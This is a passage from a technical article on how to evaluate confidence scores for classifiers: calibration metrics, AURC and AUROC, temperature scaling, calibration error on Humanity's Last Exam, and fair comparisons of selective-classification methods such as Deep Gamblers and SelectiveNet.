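Negative log-likelihood is the sum of two penalties, only one of which concerns confidence in the prediction. The first scores the stated probability that the prediction is right. The second applies only to wrong predictions and is larger when less of the remaining probability went to the true class. In the example, the first penalty is 0.33 for the 90% classifier and 0.67 for the 60% one. The second is the error rate times ln 9, which gives 0.22 and 0.88. Reducing the second penalty doesn't help a user who sees only the predicted class and its confidence, but it might help someone who also reads the list of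 alternatives, such as a doctor considering several diagnoses.

### Splitting the Brier score

Applying the Brier score to correctness leaves out the alternatives. For each prediction, take the squared difference between the confidence and the correctness label, written as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average has three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + a(1 − a).

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the accuracy of the predictions made with that confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between that accuracy and the overall accuracy, a. It is zero if accuracy is the same at every confidence level. The last term, a(1 − a), is the score that a constant confidence of a would get.

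This follows from grouping predictions by confidence. If a share p of the predictions with confidence s is right, the average squared difference between their confidence and their correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is (s − p)² + p(1 − p). Averaged over all predictions, the first part gives the calibration term and the second gives a(1 − a) minus the resolution, where a is the accuracy.

The two-level example gives the following values. In the last column, the 60% classifier has the confidences that suited the 90% one.

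| | 90% classifier, calibrated | 60% classifier, calibrated | 60% classifier, borrowed confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0.085 |
| Resolution | 0.015 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| a(1 − a) | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.241 |
| Resolution divided by a(1 − a) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With borrowed confidences, the 60% accurate classifier gets a slightly worse Brier score than the 0.240 it would get with a constant confidence of 0.6. Miscalibration cancels the entire benefit of the confidence score, although AUROC is unchanged and changing two confidence values would fix the miscalibration.

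Resolution is more than five times as large for the 60% classifier, even though it leaves out both miscalibration and the a(1 − a) term and so looks like the part to use for judging the score itself. A natural correction is to divide resolution by its maximum, a(1 − a), which gives a useless score 0 and a perfect one 1 at any accuracy. The two classifiers still differ after this correction, at 0.17 and 0.35.

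As with NAURC, normalising fixes the two ends of the scale but leaves the middle dependent on accuracy. The dependence is much stronger here, with the two-level score getting 0.36 at 50% accuracy and only 0.02 at 99%. It also runs in the opposite direction. In this example, NAURC was slightly better for the 90% classifier, while normalised resolution is twice as good for the 60% classifier. This again follows from the odds. Multiplying or dividing the odds by four moves a probability of 0.6 to 0.86 or 0.27, but a probability of 0.99 has little room to rise and falls only to 0.96.

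### Comparing log-likelihoods after tuning the temperature

Ashukha and colleagues accept log-likelihood as a metric only after temperature scaling. A network's raw outputs may be too extreme or too moderate by a roughly constant factor, and log-likelihood penalises this heavily. Temperature scaling corrects much of this error by tuning one number on held-out data, so they argue that comparing networks without it can produce an arbitrary ranking.

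One example is test-time augmentation, which averages a network's predictions over randomly altered copies of each test image. On ImageNet, it worsened the log-likelihood of ResNet-50 ensembles before tuning but improved it afterwards. Tuning also removed much of the advantage of several Bayesian methods over conventional networks on three of the architectures tested.

Ashukha and colleagues call the log-likelihood at the tuned temperature the calibrated log-likelihood. Tuning needs labelled images that the network hasn't trained on, and taking these from the training set would leave it with less training data than the networks it is compared with. The researchers instead split the test set in half, tune the temperature on one half, and compute the metric on the other. They then swap the halves, repeat the procedure with five random splits, and average the results.

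Tuning removes differences that a single constant can fix, but it does not remove the effect of accuracy. In the experiments, log-likelihood had a correlation with accuracy above 0.86 before tuning and above 0.95 after it. This fits the decomposition, because tuning mainly shrinks the calibration term, and what remains depends on resolution and accuracy. The calibrated log-likelihood is therefore a fairer way to compare entire probabilistic classifiers, but it is poorly suited to finding out which one has the better confidence score.

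In the two-level example, even if both classifiers state exactly the right probability for each score level, the penalty on their stated probability of being right is still 0.25 at 90% accuracy and 0.49 at 60%.

Temperature scaling often can't achieve such perfect calibration. Suppose the two-level classifiers choose between two classes, and the 60% one starts with the borrowed confidences of 0.97 and 0.69. The best temperature lowers these to about 0.80 and 0.58, and ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.17. The high-score predictions are now underconfident and the low-score ones are still overconfident, so no single temperature could correct both. The low-score predictions would need a confidence of 0.27 to be calibrated, but with two classes the top probability can't go below 0.5.

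Ashukha and colleagues object to choosing the temperature by ECE because an infinite temperature, which makes all class probabilities equal, would minimise it. This is true for a model that predicts at random among equally common classes. But raising a trained network's temperature to any finite value does not change its predicted classes, so at a very high temperature, a ten-class network with 90% accuracy would have a confidence near 0.1 and an ECE near 0.8.

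### Calibration figures on a very hard exam

Language-model benchmarks sometimes report calibration error alongside accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent example, with 2,500 expert-level questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Models must state their confidence in each answer. The benchmark uses root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. However the answers are binned, this error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. A model that is right on 5% of the questions and 80% confident on average therefore has an RMS calibration error of at least 75 percentage points.

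The first models tested all had calibration errors above 70 points. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe these models as giving wrong answers with high confidence instead of acknowledging uncertainty. Scale Labs, on its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, calls such figures strong evidence of confabulation.

The organisers built low accuracy into the exam, however, by rejecting questions that leading models could answer. This can make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The filter removes those 800. If the model answers the other 200 as before, it is still 80% confident but always wrong, a gap of 80 points between confidence and accuracy. The filtering did not use newer models, so it probably affects them less, but the same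 questions may still mislead them.

By November 2026, the leaderboard listed calibration errors for 53 models. The 22 models with accuracy below 10% had errors between 69 and 89 points, and the six with accuracy above 40% had errors between 20 and 51. The least accurate model had 2.7% accuracy and an error of 89, while the most accurate had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39, so calibration error fell by almost as many points as accuracy rose.

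We can estimate how much of this pattern accuracy alone could produce by changing only the accuracy and keeping the two-level score's confidences at 0.97 and 0.69 and its AUROC at 0.80.

| Accuracy | RMS calibration error, two-level score | Models within one point of that accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71 | 76 to 89 |
| 25% | 55 | 50 to 67 |
| 46% | 40 | 20 and 51 |
| 55% | 33 | 39 |

A score with constant ranking quality and constant confidences would show much the same decline. The fall from above 80 points to below 40 is therefore not in itself evidence that newer models are better at recognising their own errors, though the real models' scores may still differ in quality.

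Corrections to the exam provide a more direct test, since they raise accuracy without any change to the models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check the questions and answers, and revised 1,143 items. They then tested the models on the original and corrected versions. These are the results for text-only items whose question or answer had changed:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
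|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 70 | 28 |

Across the seven models with published figures, accuracy on these items rose by 30 to 40 points and calibration error fell by 29 to 42. On the full exam, where most items hadn't changed, accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points and calibration error fell by 7 to 10. Zhai and colleagues conclude that flawed items distort confidence-based evaluation, and the corrected figures are surely closer to the truth. Some corrections reworded the question, which could change a model's answer or stated confidence, so the test isn't perfectly clean. Where only the answer key was wrong, the correction changes only the correctness labels.

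Accuracy can't explain every difference in calibration error on the leaderboard. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the model with 46.44% accuracy and a calibration error of 51 points as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Another model has 46.50% accuracy but an error of only 20 points. Its average confidence can be at most about 67%, so it is much less overconfident than Gemini would be if Gemini's calibration error comes from uniformly high confidence. But the other model may have achieved this by stating lower confidence on every question. A model with similar accuracy that always stated 46% confidence would have an even lower calibration error, though its confidence scores would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC would distinguish these cases, but Scale Labs doesn't report it.

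## What does a comparison on one trained model show?

The distortions described so far arise when classifiers make different errors. Someone who only wants to know which of several confidence scores suits a given classifier can avoid them by computing every score for the same predictions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on the test inputs and store the raw outputs, the predictions and their correctness labels.
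3. Compute every confidence score for the stored predictions. If a score has settings to tune, tune them on separate labelled inputs.
4. Draw random resamples of the test set and compare the scores on the same resamples.
5. Repeat all this with other training runs, architectures and data.

From the second step onwards, accuracy is the same for every score, so no score can look better because it was tested on more errors or on errors that are easier to detect. DenseNet-m could not be included in such a comparison because its predictions differ from those of the original network.

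*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) follows most of these steps with two networks that check chest X-rays for twelve kinds of finding. It tests whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, help detect errors. Its map-based score, enrichment, is higher when the highlighted area is concentrated on the chest. The paper compares enrichment with the margin, which is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for reporting a finding. Each network made 303,768 decisions on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

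It is better to store the predictions than to rely on frozen weights. When the researchers reran one network with the same weights but a different version of a software library, 553 of 305,676 decisions changed. They used the recomputed outputs for every comparison of scores.

Patients were randomly resampled 1,000 times, and the metrics for all the scores were computed on each draw. A draw with many hard cases affects every score, so much of this variation cancels when two scores are compared on the same draw. At the training hospital, the margin of one network had an AUROC of 0.646 for detecting wrong positive decisions, with a 95% interval from 0.632 to 0.662. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based score changed AUROC by 0.002, with a paired interval from −0.001 to 0.005. Two separate intervals, each about 0.03 wide, could not have ruled out a much larger gain.

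### Which metrics have to agree

When the predictions are fixed, AURC, E-AURC and NAURC differ only by constants, so they rank confidence scores in the same order. AUROC and AUGRC also rank the scores in the same order as each other, because AUGRC decreases linearly as AUROC increases. The two groups can produce different rankings.

The theorem by Ding and colleagues limits this disagreement. At equal accuracy, a score with the better ROC curve throughout also has the better risk-coverage curve throughout, and vice versa. Suppose scores A and B withhold the same number of predictions. If A keeps fewer errors than B, it withholds more errors and fewer correct predictions, so its point on the ROC curve is higher and further left than B's. If A keeps more errors than B, its point is lower and further right, and since ROC curves never fall, A's curve must pass below B's point.

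So if one score's curve is at least as good as another's everywhere, AURC and AUROC can't rank the second score higher. Ding and colleagues note that the same equivalence was already known for ROC and precision-recall curves, so this also holds for AUPR. The theorem requires equal accuracy but not identical predictions.

If the curves cross, the ranking of the scores can depend on the metric. Cattelan and Silva report figures for two confidence scores on EfficientNet-B0, a network that classifies 77.7% of ImageNet images correctly. The scores are the maximum softmax probability and the logits margin, which is the gap between the two largest raw outputs, or logits. The E-AURC and AUGRC values in the table are calculated from the published figures.

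| Metric | Maximum softmax probability | Logits margin | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.0685 | 0.0663 | Logits margin |
| E-AURC | 0.0416 | 0.0394 | Logits margin |
| NAURC | 0.212 | 0.201 | Logits margin |
| AUROC | 0.857 | 0.854 | Softmax |
| AUGRC | 0.0496 | 0.0502 | Softmax |

Accuracy cannot explain this disagreement, since both scores apply to the same predictions. AURC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, so the logits margin probably places fewer errors there but does worse further down. If so, an operator should prefer it when answering only a small share of inputs, but not when answering most of them. If the operator knows the coverage in advance, the error rate at that coverage is a better basis for choosing a score than any area under a curve.

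The two groups can disagree only up to a limit, so published figures can be checked against it. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, with an accuracy of 85.6%, Cattelan and Silva list a score with a NAURC of 0.194 and an AUROC of only 0.68. The score is the negative entropy of the class probabilities after temperature tuning, and it is high when the probability is concentrated on a few classes. But at this accuracy, no ordering with an AUROC of 0.68 can have a NAURC below about 0.37, the value reached when all the errors are adjacent in the ranking. Either one figure is a mistake or the software treated ties differently in the two calculations. Ties are plausible because many entropies round to exactly zero at a very low temperature.

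### Scores that change the prediction

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles don't fit directly into this procedure, because averaging several sets of outputs can change the predicted class. A researcher can still test them as confidence scores by keeping the original prediction. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.48 and "dog" 0.46, but the averages over 30 dropout runs are 0.44 and 0.49. The prediction stays "cat", and its new score is 0.44, because 0.49 is the confidence in "dog". If the system predicts "dog" instead, it is a different classifier with its own correctness labels, and the researcher should describe it as one.

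Keeping the original prediction leaves out any corrections that averaging would have made, which are often the main reason for building an ensemble. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their study. Running a network several times takes a lot of compute, and they cite evidence that ensembles are better at predicting but not especially good at estimating uncertainty.

Galil and colleagues compared dropout with the ordinary softmax score on 11 ImageNet networks, and let dropout change the predictions as well as the scores. They averaged the class probabilities over 30 dropout runs and used the entropy of the average as the score. VGG16's accuracy fell only from 73.36% to 73.33%, but its AUROC fell from 86.76% to 85.02%. Across all 11 networks, AUROC fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points, while accuracy fell by no more than 0.22 points.

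A 0.03-point drop in accuracy is a net loss of 15 correct predictions on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If only those 15 predictions changed, relabeling them from correct to incorrect could lower AUROC by at most about 0.1 points, far less than the 1.74 points observed. However, dropout may have corrected some errors and introduced slightly more, and the total number of changed predictions can't be determined from the net drop.

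A bigger problem is that the comparison adds dropout and replaces the maximum softmax probability with entropy at the same time. Cattelan and Silva compared the two scores without dropout runs, on a version of VGG16 that lacks batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training. AUROC was 86.60% with the maximum softmax probability and 85.55% with entropy, a difference of 1.05 points. For the same network, Galil and colleagues report a fall of 1.66 points with dropout, from 86.63% to 84.97%. Switching to entropy could therefore account for about 1.05 of those 1.66 points. Dropout still doesn't seem to help, but most of the apparent fall in AUROC may come from the choice of entropy. Computing both scores with and without dropout, always for the original predictions, would separate the two effects.

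### Repairing the scores of 84 frozen classifiers

Cattelan and Silva ran the largest test of this kind, on 84 ImageNet classifiers from public repositories. They combined six basic scores with several adjustments of the raw outputs, without changing the weights or the predictions. In each of ten random splits, they tuned the scores on 5,000 validation images and tested them on the other 45,000.

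The most successful score subtracts the mean from an input's raw outputs, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

score = (z_max − m) / (Σ |z_j − m|^p)^(1/p).

Here z_j is the raw output for class j, z_max is the largest of these outputs and m is their mean. Only p needs tuning, and trying the whole numbers from 0 to 10 is enough. A larger p gives more weight to the classes with the largest outputs.

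An invented example with 1,000 classes shows how this can change the order of two predictions.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest raw output | 6 | 6 |
| Second largest | 2 | 5.5 |
| Each of the other 998 | 0 | −3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Normalised score with p = 5 | 0.999 | 0.894 |

The first input has a clear winner and the second is nearly a tie, but the softmax score is higher for the second. This is because each of the 998 unlikely classes takes a little probability from the winner, and for the first input these small amounts add up to more than two thirds of the total. They barely affect the normalised score. Something similar happens in real networks such as EfficientNet-B3, where the classes ranked hundredth or lower together carried about twice the weight of the runner-up in the softmax calculation.

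The normalised score improved NAURC by a worthwhile amount for 58 of the 84 classifiers. The table gives six examples, including some where the score did not help.

| Classifier | Accuracy | NAURC, softmax score | NAURC, normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.440 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 0.322 | 0.168 |
| ViT-B/16-SAM | 80.2% | 0.157 | 0.158 |
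| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 0.212 | 0.176 |
| VGG16, no batch normalisation | 71.6% | 0.184 | 0.202 |

The largest improvement, 62%, was for EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the lowest AUROC in the study by Galil and colleagues and could not get below a 5% error rate with the softmax score. With the normalised score, it could classify 55.3% of the images at a 2% error rate, and its AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.87. The predictions are the same with either score, so the whole improvement comes from the change of score.

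The exact formula made little difference on this network. The logits margin, which needs no tuning, reduced NAURC to 0.194, and softmax with a temperature chosen to minimise AURC reduced it to 0.196. Choosing the temperature by log-likelihood, the usual method, reduced it only to 0.351. The normalised score's practical advantage is that it needs little tuning data. Fewer than 500 labelled images worked almost as well as 5,000.

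Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that improved most tended to be underconfident, with top probabilities that were too low. The researchers had expected overconfidence to be the problem. They suspect the cause is training techniques such as label smoothing, which teaches a network to leave some probability on every wrong class, but they did not test this.

The larger improvement in ranking did not bring the better calibration. The softmax score had an average ECE of 0.131, and tuning the temperature by log-likelihood reduced this to 0.030. A version of the normalised score that still produces probabilities improved ranking almost twice as much as the tuning did, but its ECE was 0.108. Even with the predictions held fixed, evaluators therefore still have to decide whether the score is for abstaining or for stating a probability.

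### What the repair means for rankings of architectures

With the softmax score, a more accurate network could easily have a worse AURC. EfficientNet-V2-XL was eight points more accurate than EfficientNet-B0, but its AURC was slightly worse, at 0.0697 against 0.0685. With the normalised score, the AURC was 0.0336 for EfficientNet-V2-XL and 0.0615 for EfficientNet-B0. Across all 84 classifiers, ranking by AURC with the normalised score gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy. The coverage available at a required accuracy also closely followed the classifier's overall accuracy.

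Part of this is built into AURC, which improves with accuracy even if the score gets no better. The narrowing of NAURC's range is more informative. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, NAURC ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 with the softmax score, but only from about 0.15 to 0.17 with the better of the two scores for each classifier. With so little variation left in score quality, accuracy accounts for most of the remaining variation in AURC.

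Galil and colleagues ranked architectures by how well the maximum softmax probability worked as a confidence score, with some vision transformers at the top and EfficientNet-V2 near the bottom. These rankings are valid for someone who uses the softmax score unmodified. They are weak evidence that one architecture's raw outputs contain more information about its errors than another's, because the softmax score may not capture all of that information.

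Two networks from the dispute about AUROC illustrate this. Before the repair, ViT-B/32-SAM looked better than EfficientNet-V2-XL to anyone who needed over 95% accuracy. But at a 2% error rate, EfficientNet-V2-XL can answer 55.3% of the images after the repair, compared with only 36.2% for ViT-B/32-SAM.

Galil and colleagues checked whether temperature scaling changed their rankings. It closed much of the gap for the weaker networks, but the order of the families stayed similar. However, they tuned the temperature by log-likelihood, which leaves most of the problem in place for a network like EfficientNet-V2-XL. A better repair can remove most of the difference between two networks. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16-SAM have accuracies within a point of each other, and their NAURCs differ by 0.164 with the softmax score but by only 0.010 if each uses the better of its two scores.

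ViT-B/16-SAM, a vision transformer, keeps that small lead over ResNet-50. ViT-B/32-SAM no longer leads EfficientNet-V2-XL, since both now have a NAURC of 0.169. ViT-L/16-384 is still ahead of both, at 0.147, but it is also more accurate. These networks make different errors, so the remaining gaps may not be due to the scores. A fairer ranking of architectures would at least give each one a well-chosen score first, much as Ashukha and colleagues tune the temperature before comparing log-likelihoods.

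### How far the result carries

A comparison on one trained classifier can identify the best score for that classifier, but a different score may be best for another. The normalised score is far better than softmax on EfficientNet-V2-XL and worse on VGG16, where no other score that Cattelan and Silva tried gave a noticeable improvement over softmax. They recommend checking on the tuning images whether a new score beats softmax, and keeping softmax if it does not. Their average NAURC gain of 0.069 assumes this choice, because it counts a classifier with a loss or a negligible gain as zero. It therefore does not measure the average effect of switching every classifier to the normalised score.

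The published uncertainties understate how much results would vary between fresh sets of images, because any two test sets of 45,000 images from the same 50,000 overlap heavily. For the accuracy of EfficientNet-V2-XL, the standard deviation over the ten splits is 0.05 points, whereas ordinary sampling error for 45,000 images would be about 0.17 points. A NAURC gain of 0.27 is large enough that this makes no difference, but small differences between scores may be less certain than they look. Resampling the images with replacement, as in the fourth step of the procedure, would better estimate this uncertainty.

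Neither study measures the effect of retraining. The 84 classifiers include many architectures but no architecture trained more than once with different random seeds, and Chapagai and colleagues report one trained network for each of their two architectures. A retrained network would make somewhat different errors, so a small advantage for one score might disappear.

A score chosen on one dataset can still be a good choice on new data, at least when the images are similar. Cattelan and Silva tuned the score for ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images and tested it on artificially corrupted ones. At the second of five corruption levels, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. The system could get back to 80.8% by answering only 52.3% of the images with the softmax score, or 58.6% with the normalised score.

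The chest X-ray results are less encouraging. For the convolutional network, DenseNet-121, enrichment was no use at the training hospital, where its AUROC was 0.484, but its AUROC in Hanoi was 0.618. The weights were the same, but the network reported a different mix of findings and made different errors, so the correctness labels used to evaluate the scores also differed. A combined score fitted at the training hospital gave slightly lower confidence when enrichment was high, which was the wrong direction for Hanoi. Including enrichment in the combined score reduced AUROC in Hanoi by 0.023 (interval 0.016 to 0.032) and worsened AURC from 0.415 to 0.427. The vision transformer showed no such reversal. Compared directly, the margin detected wrong positive decisions better than enrichment did for both networks at all three sites.

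## How can methods that change the classifier be compared?

Comparing confidence scores on one trained network excludes methods that train the network differently. Such methods may change both the classifier's accuracy and how well its score identifies errors. A fair comparison has to count both changes because users benefit from both, but researchers also want to know which produced an improvement.

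*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) is a typical case. It guides training with a running average of the network's own predictions and gives the network an extra output for abstaining. The paper compares this method on CIFAR-10 with Deep Gamblers, which also trains an abstention output, and with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network. The table gives selective risk in percent, and the last column is calculated from the others.

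| Method | 100% coverage | 95% coverage | 90% coverage | Share of errors withheld at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Adaptive Training | 6.05 | 3.37 | 1.93 | 71% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12 | 3.49 | 2.19 | 68% |
| Ordinary network, softmax score | 6.79 | 4.55 | 2.89 | 62% |

At 90% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training has a risk 0.96 points lower than the ordinary network. Its risk is already 0.74 points lower at full coverage, where the confidence scores have no effect. If it had withheld only 62% of its errors at 90% coverage, as the ordinary network does, its risk would have been about 2.6%. By this calculation, roughly a third of the gain comes from accuracy and the rest from withholding a larger share of the errors. If we instead change the share first and the accuracy second, accuracy contributes about a quarter.

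We can't tell from the table why the new method withholds a larger share. The abstention output may be a better score, or the new training may have made the network's errors easier to detect with any score. The figures for the other methods come from the papers that introduced them, so training details may also differ.

### Total effect and effect at equal accuracy

A method's total effect is the difference it makes to the system someone would deploy, including any change in accuracy. Its effect at equal accuracy is the difference that would remain if the classifiers made errors equally often. The two effects can have opposite signs.

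Suppose an ordinary network makes 200 errors on 1,000 inputs. Half of the errors are easy to detect because their confidence scores are lower than those of all the other predictions. The other half are hard to detect because their scores are like those of correct predictions. A new training method corrects the easy errors and gives those predictions scores like those of the other correct ones.

| | Ordinary training | New training |
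|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Selective risk at 100% coverage | 20% | 10% |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 11.1% | 10% |
| AUGRC | 0.060 | 0.050 |

The new system is better at every coverage, although its score is now useless for finding the remaining errors. Someone who compared only AUROC would reject it. Someone who stopped the new training early, at 80% accuracy, might find the easy errors still there and AUROC still at 0.75, so the method would appear to make no difference.

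Conditioning on accuracy can hide a real benefit, because the method may have been designed to reduce errors. It can also leave the original problem unsolved, because two equally accurate classifiers may still make different errors. Making the accuracies equal usually requires changing something else, such as training length or network size, which may itself affect the score.

### Swapping the score on the retrained network

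One control is to keep the new training method but replace its confidence score. This suits SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, which Rabanser and Papernot group together because in each the network learns to predict and to reject at the same time.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes how two of them work. SelectiveNet has one branch for the prediction, another for a score between 0 and 1 that decides whether to answer, and an auxiliary branch that matters only during training. Deep Gamblers turns a task with C classes into one with C + 1, and the probability of the additional class serves as the signal to abstain. (The paper also says that SelectiveNet works without changing the training process, but the method has its own loss function, so the classifier may well change too.)

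Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, tested whether these methods succeed because of their added outputs. They discarded the added output after training and used the maximum softmax probability of the remaining classes as the score. Here are the selective risks at 80% coverage on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Training | Method's own score | Softmax score |
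|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 4.99% |
| SelectiveNet | 6.00% | 4.47% |
| Deep Gamblers | 5.21% | 4.52% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 5.20% | 4.46% |

All three methods do worse than an ordinary network when they use their own scores, but better when they use the softmax score. For Deep Gamblers, the new training lowers the risk by 0.47 points, and using the added output as the score then raises it by 0.69 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that these methods succeed because they train a classifier that generalises better, not because of their selection mechanisms.

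An invented example with two classes shows how the scores can disagree. On one image, Deep Gamblers gives "cat" a probability of 0.60, "dog" 0.30 and abstention 0.10. On another, it gives 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The second image is far more doubtful when judged by the abstention output. But removing that output and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 raises the probability of "cat" to 0.67 for the first image and 0.91 for the second, which makes the first image the more doubtful one.

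Each row of the table compares two scores for the same retrained network, so accuracy can't explain the difference between them. The softmax column compares different networks, so a lower risk there could come from fewer errors or from a softmax score that ranks errors better. Swapping the score doesn't show which, so the conclusion about better classifiers also requires the error rates at full coverage.

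The swap doesn't always help, and in the same paper Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10 is an exception. Jaeger and colleagues also tried a swap for Deep Gamblers in their benchmark, FD-Shifts, because they suspected that the method's loss function might improve the classifier itself. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 on test images similar to the training images. The softmax scores are averages over 50 dropout runs.

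| Data | Ordinary training, softmax | Deep Gamblers training, softmax | Deep Gamblers training, own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 52.6 | 54.8 | 101 |
| BREEDS | 7.79 | 7.05 | 11.0 |
| CAMELYON (tissue) | 6.93 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 66.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.29 | 5.39 |
| SVHN | 4.75 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The softmax score is better than the method's own score on five of the six collections, and the new training helps on four. This swap isolates the effect of the score less well than the one by Feng and colleagues, because averaging over dropout runs may also change some predictions.

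The benefit of the training may not carry over to new data. Deep Gamblers training improved the AURC of the softmax score on familiar tissue images, but worsened it from 151 to 273 on images from other clinical sites. Results on this collection varied a lot between training runs, so Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of the usual five.

Rabanser and colleagues made the swap standard in their study of privacy. SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training both use the softmax score there, so any difference from the ordinary network comes from training. On CIFAR-10 without privacy, Self-Adaptive Training almost halved E-AURC, from 0.019 to 0.010. With the strongest privacy it gave no benefit (0.214, against 0.205 for the ordinary network). E-AURC also depends on accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the ranking changed.

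### The same architecture and training for every method

FD-Shifts uses the same architecture and training procedure for all scores, except where a method requires a change, so its results estimate each method's total effect.

This is most clearly needed for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Earlier work had reported leading results for it on a large pretrained vision transformer (ViT), while many other scores had been tested on smaller convolutional networks. Jaeger and colleagues ran the softmax score on both kinds of network. AURC is again multiplied by 1,000.

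| Classifier and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, softmax | 5.62 | 70.2 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis distance | 1.48 | 21.4 |
| ViT, softmax | 0.95 | 14.2 |

The third row shows that the roughly 70% reduction in AURC between the first two rows comes from the transformer, and that the Mahalanobis distance makes the result worse. Jaeger and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage came from its accuracy, and that its scores ranked predictions about as well as the convolutional network's.

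Even this comparison depended on numerical precision. The transformer was so confident that many of its top probabilities rounded to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit format, so they could not be ranked. On CIFAR-10, the softmax score had an AURC of 3.48 with 32 bits, which would have made it worse than the Mahalanobis distance, but 0.95 with 64 bits, which made it better. Its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.95, while accuracy stayed at 98.76%. Using the same architecture is therefore not enough for a fair comparison if rounding removes information from the baseline's scores.

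A method can have a better confidence score than another but perform worse as a whole system. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, is an example. Its original publication reported a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout improved the classifier's accuracy and had a lower, and therefore better, AURC on CIFAR-10 (5.23 against 5.32) and CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 72.7). An operator who wants few errors among the accepted answers would on average do better with dropout, though the difference on CIFAR-10 is small. The original result still holds as a comparison of how well each score separates its own classifier's errors from its correct answers.

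Most of dropout's advantage seems to come from averaging the predictions rather than from any special measure of uncertainty. FD-Shifts includes several ways of summarising the 50 runs. On CIFAR-100, the AURC was 67.0 for the highest average probability, 72.4 for the entropy of the average, and 76.9 for mutual information, which measures how much the runs disagree. It was 70.2 for the ordinary softmax score without averaging. No entropy-based summary did better than the highest average probability on familiar images in the other five collections either.

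Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the published methods they tested beats a simple softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. The baseline, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on familiar images, corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images did better when the images belonged to new classes, especially those from an unrelated collection.

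The softmax baselines fell well short of the best method in at least one case. On the familiar CAMELYON images, the better softmax baseline had an AURC of 6.93, compared with 5.04 for ConfidNet and 4.08 for Deep Gamblers. ConfidNet also did better than softmax on images from other sites, with an AURC of 132 against 143. The benchmark supports using the softmax score as the default, but a method that fails on wildlife photographs may still be useful for tissue images.

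### Stopping at the same accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe accuracy alignment as the default way to remove a selective-classification metric's bias towards accurate classifiers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) has an appendix on why this alignment is important. The simplest version stops training each classifier when it reaches the accuracy of the weakest one. All the classifiers then make about the same number of errors, so their lowest possible AURC is about the same.

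One weakness of stopping a classifier's training early to match a weaker competitor is that nobody would deploy the resulting classifier. The comparison describes an intermediate stage of training, and the methods may rank differently by the end. Stopping early also makes the stronger method's score look better than it would in use if the last part of training mostly removes easy errors, as in the example of the 200 errors, and worse if that part mostly improves the score.

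Stopping training early to match accuracy can also change the score directly. Rabanser and colleagues recommend a method that saves copies of the network during training and counts how often their predictions disagree with the final network's, giving more weight to late disagreements. A shorter training run gives a shorter history of predictions and, for some inputs, a different final prediction, so it changes both the classifier and the evidence used to compute the score.

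Comparing this method with the final network's softmax score doesn't require alignment, because both apply to the same predictions. Alignment becomes relevant when we compare the method with an ensemble or SelectiveNet. Alignment fails with differential privacy because stopping early also makes a network more private, so Rabanser and colleagues used their accuracy-normalized score instead.

They also measured, with every network fully trained, how many inputs a private network can answer while matching the non-private network's accuracy at full coverage. The results below are for the softmax score.

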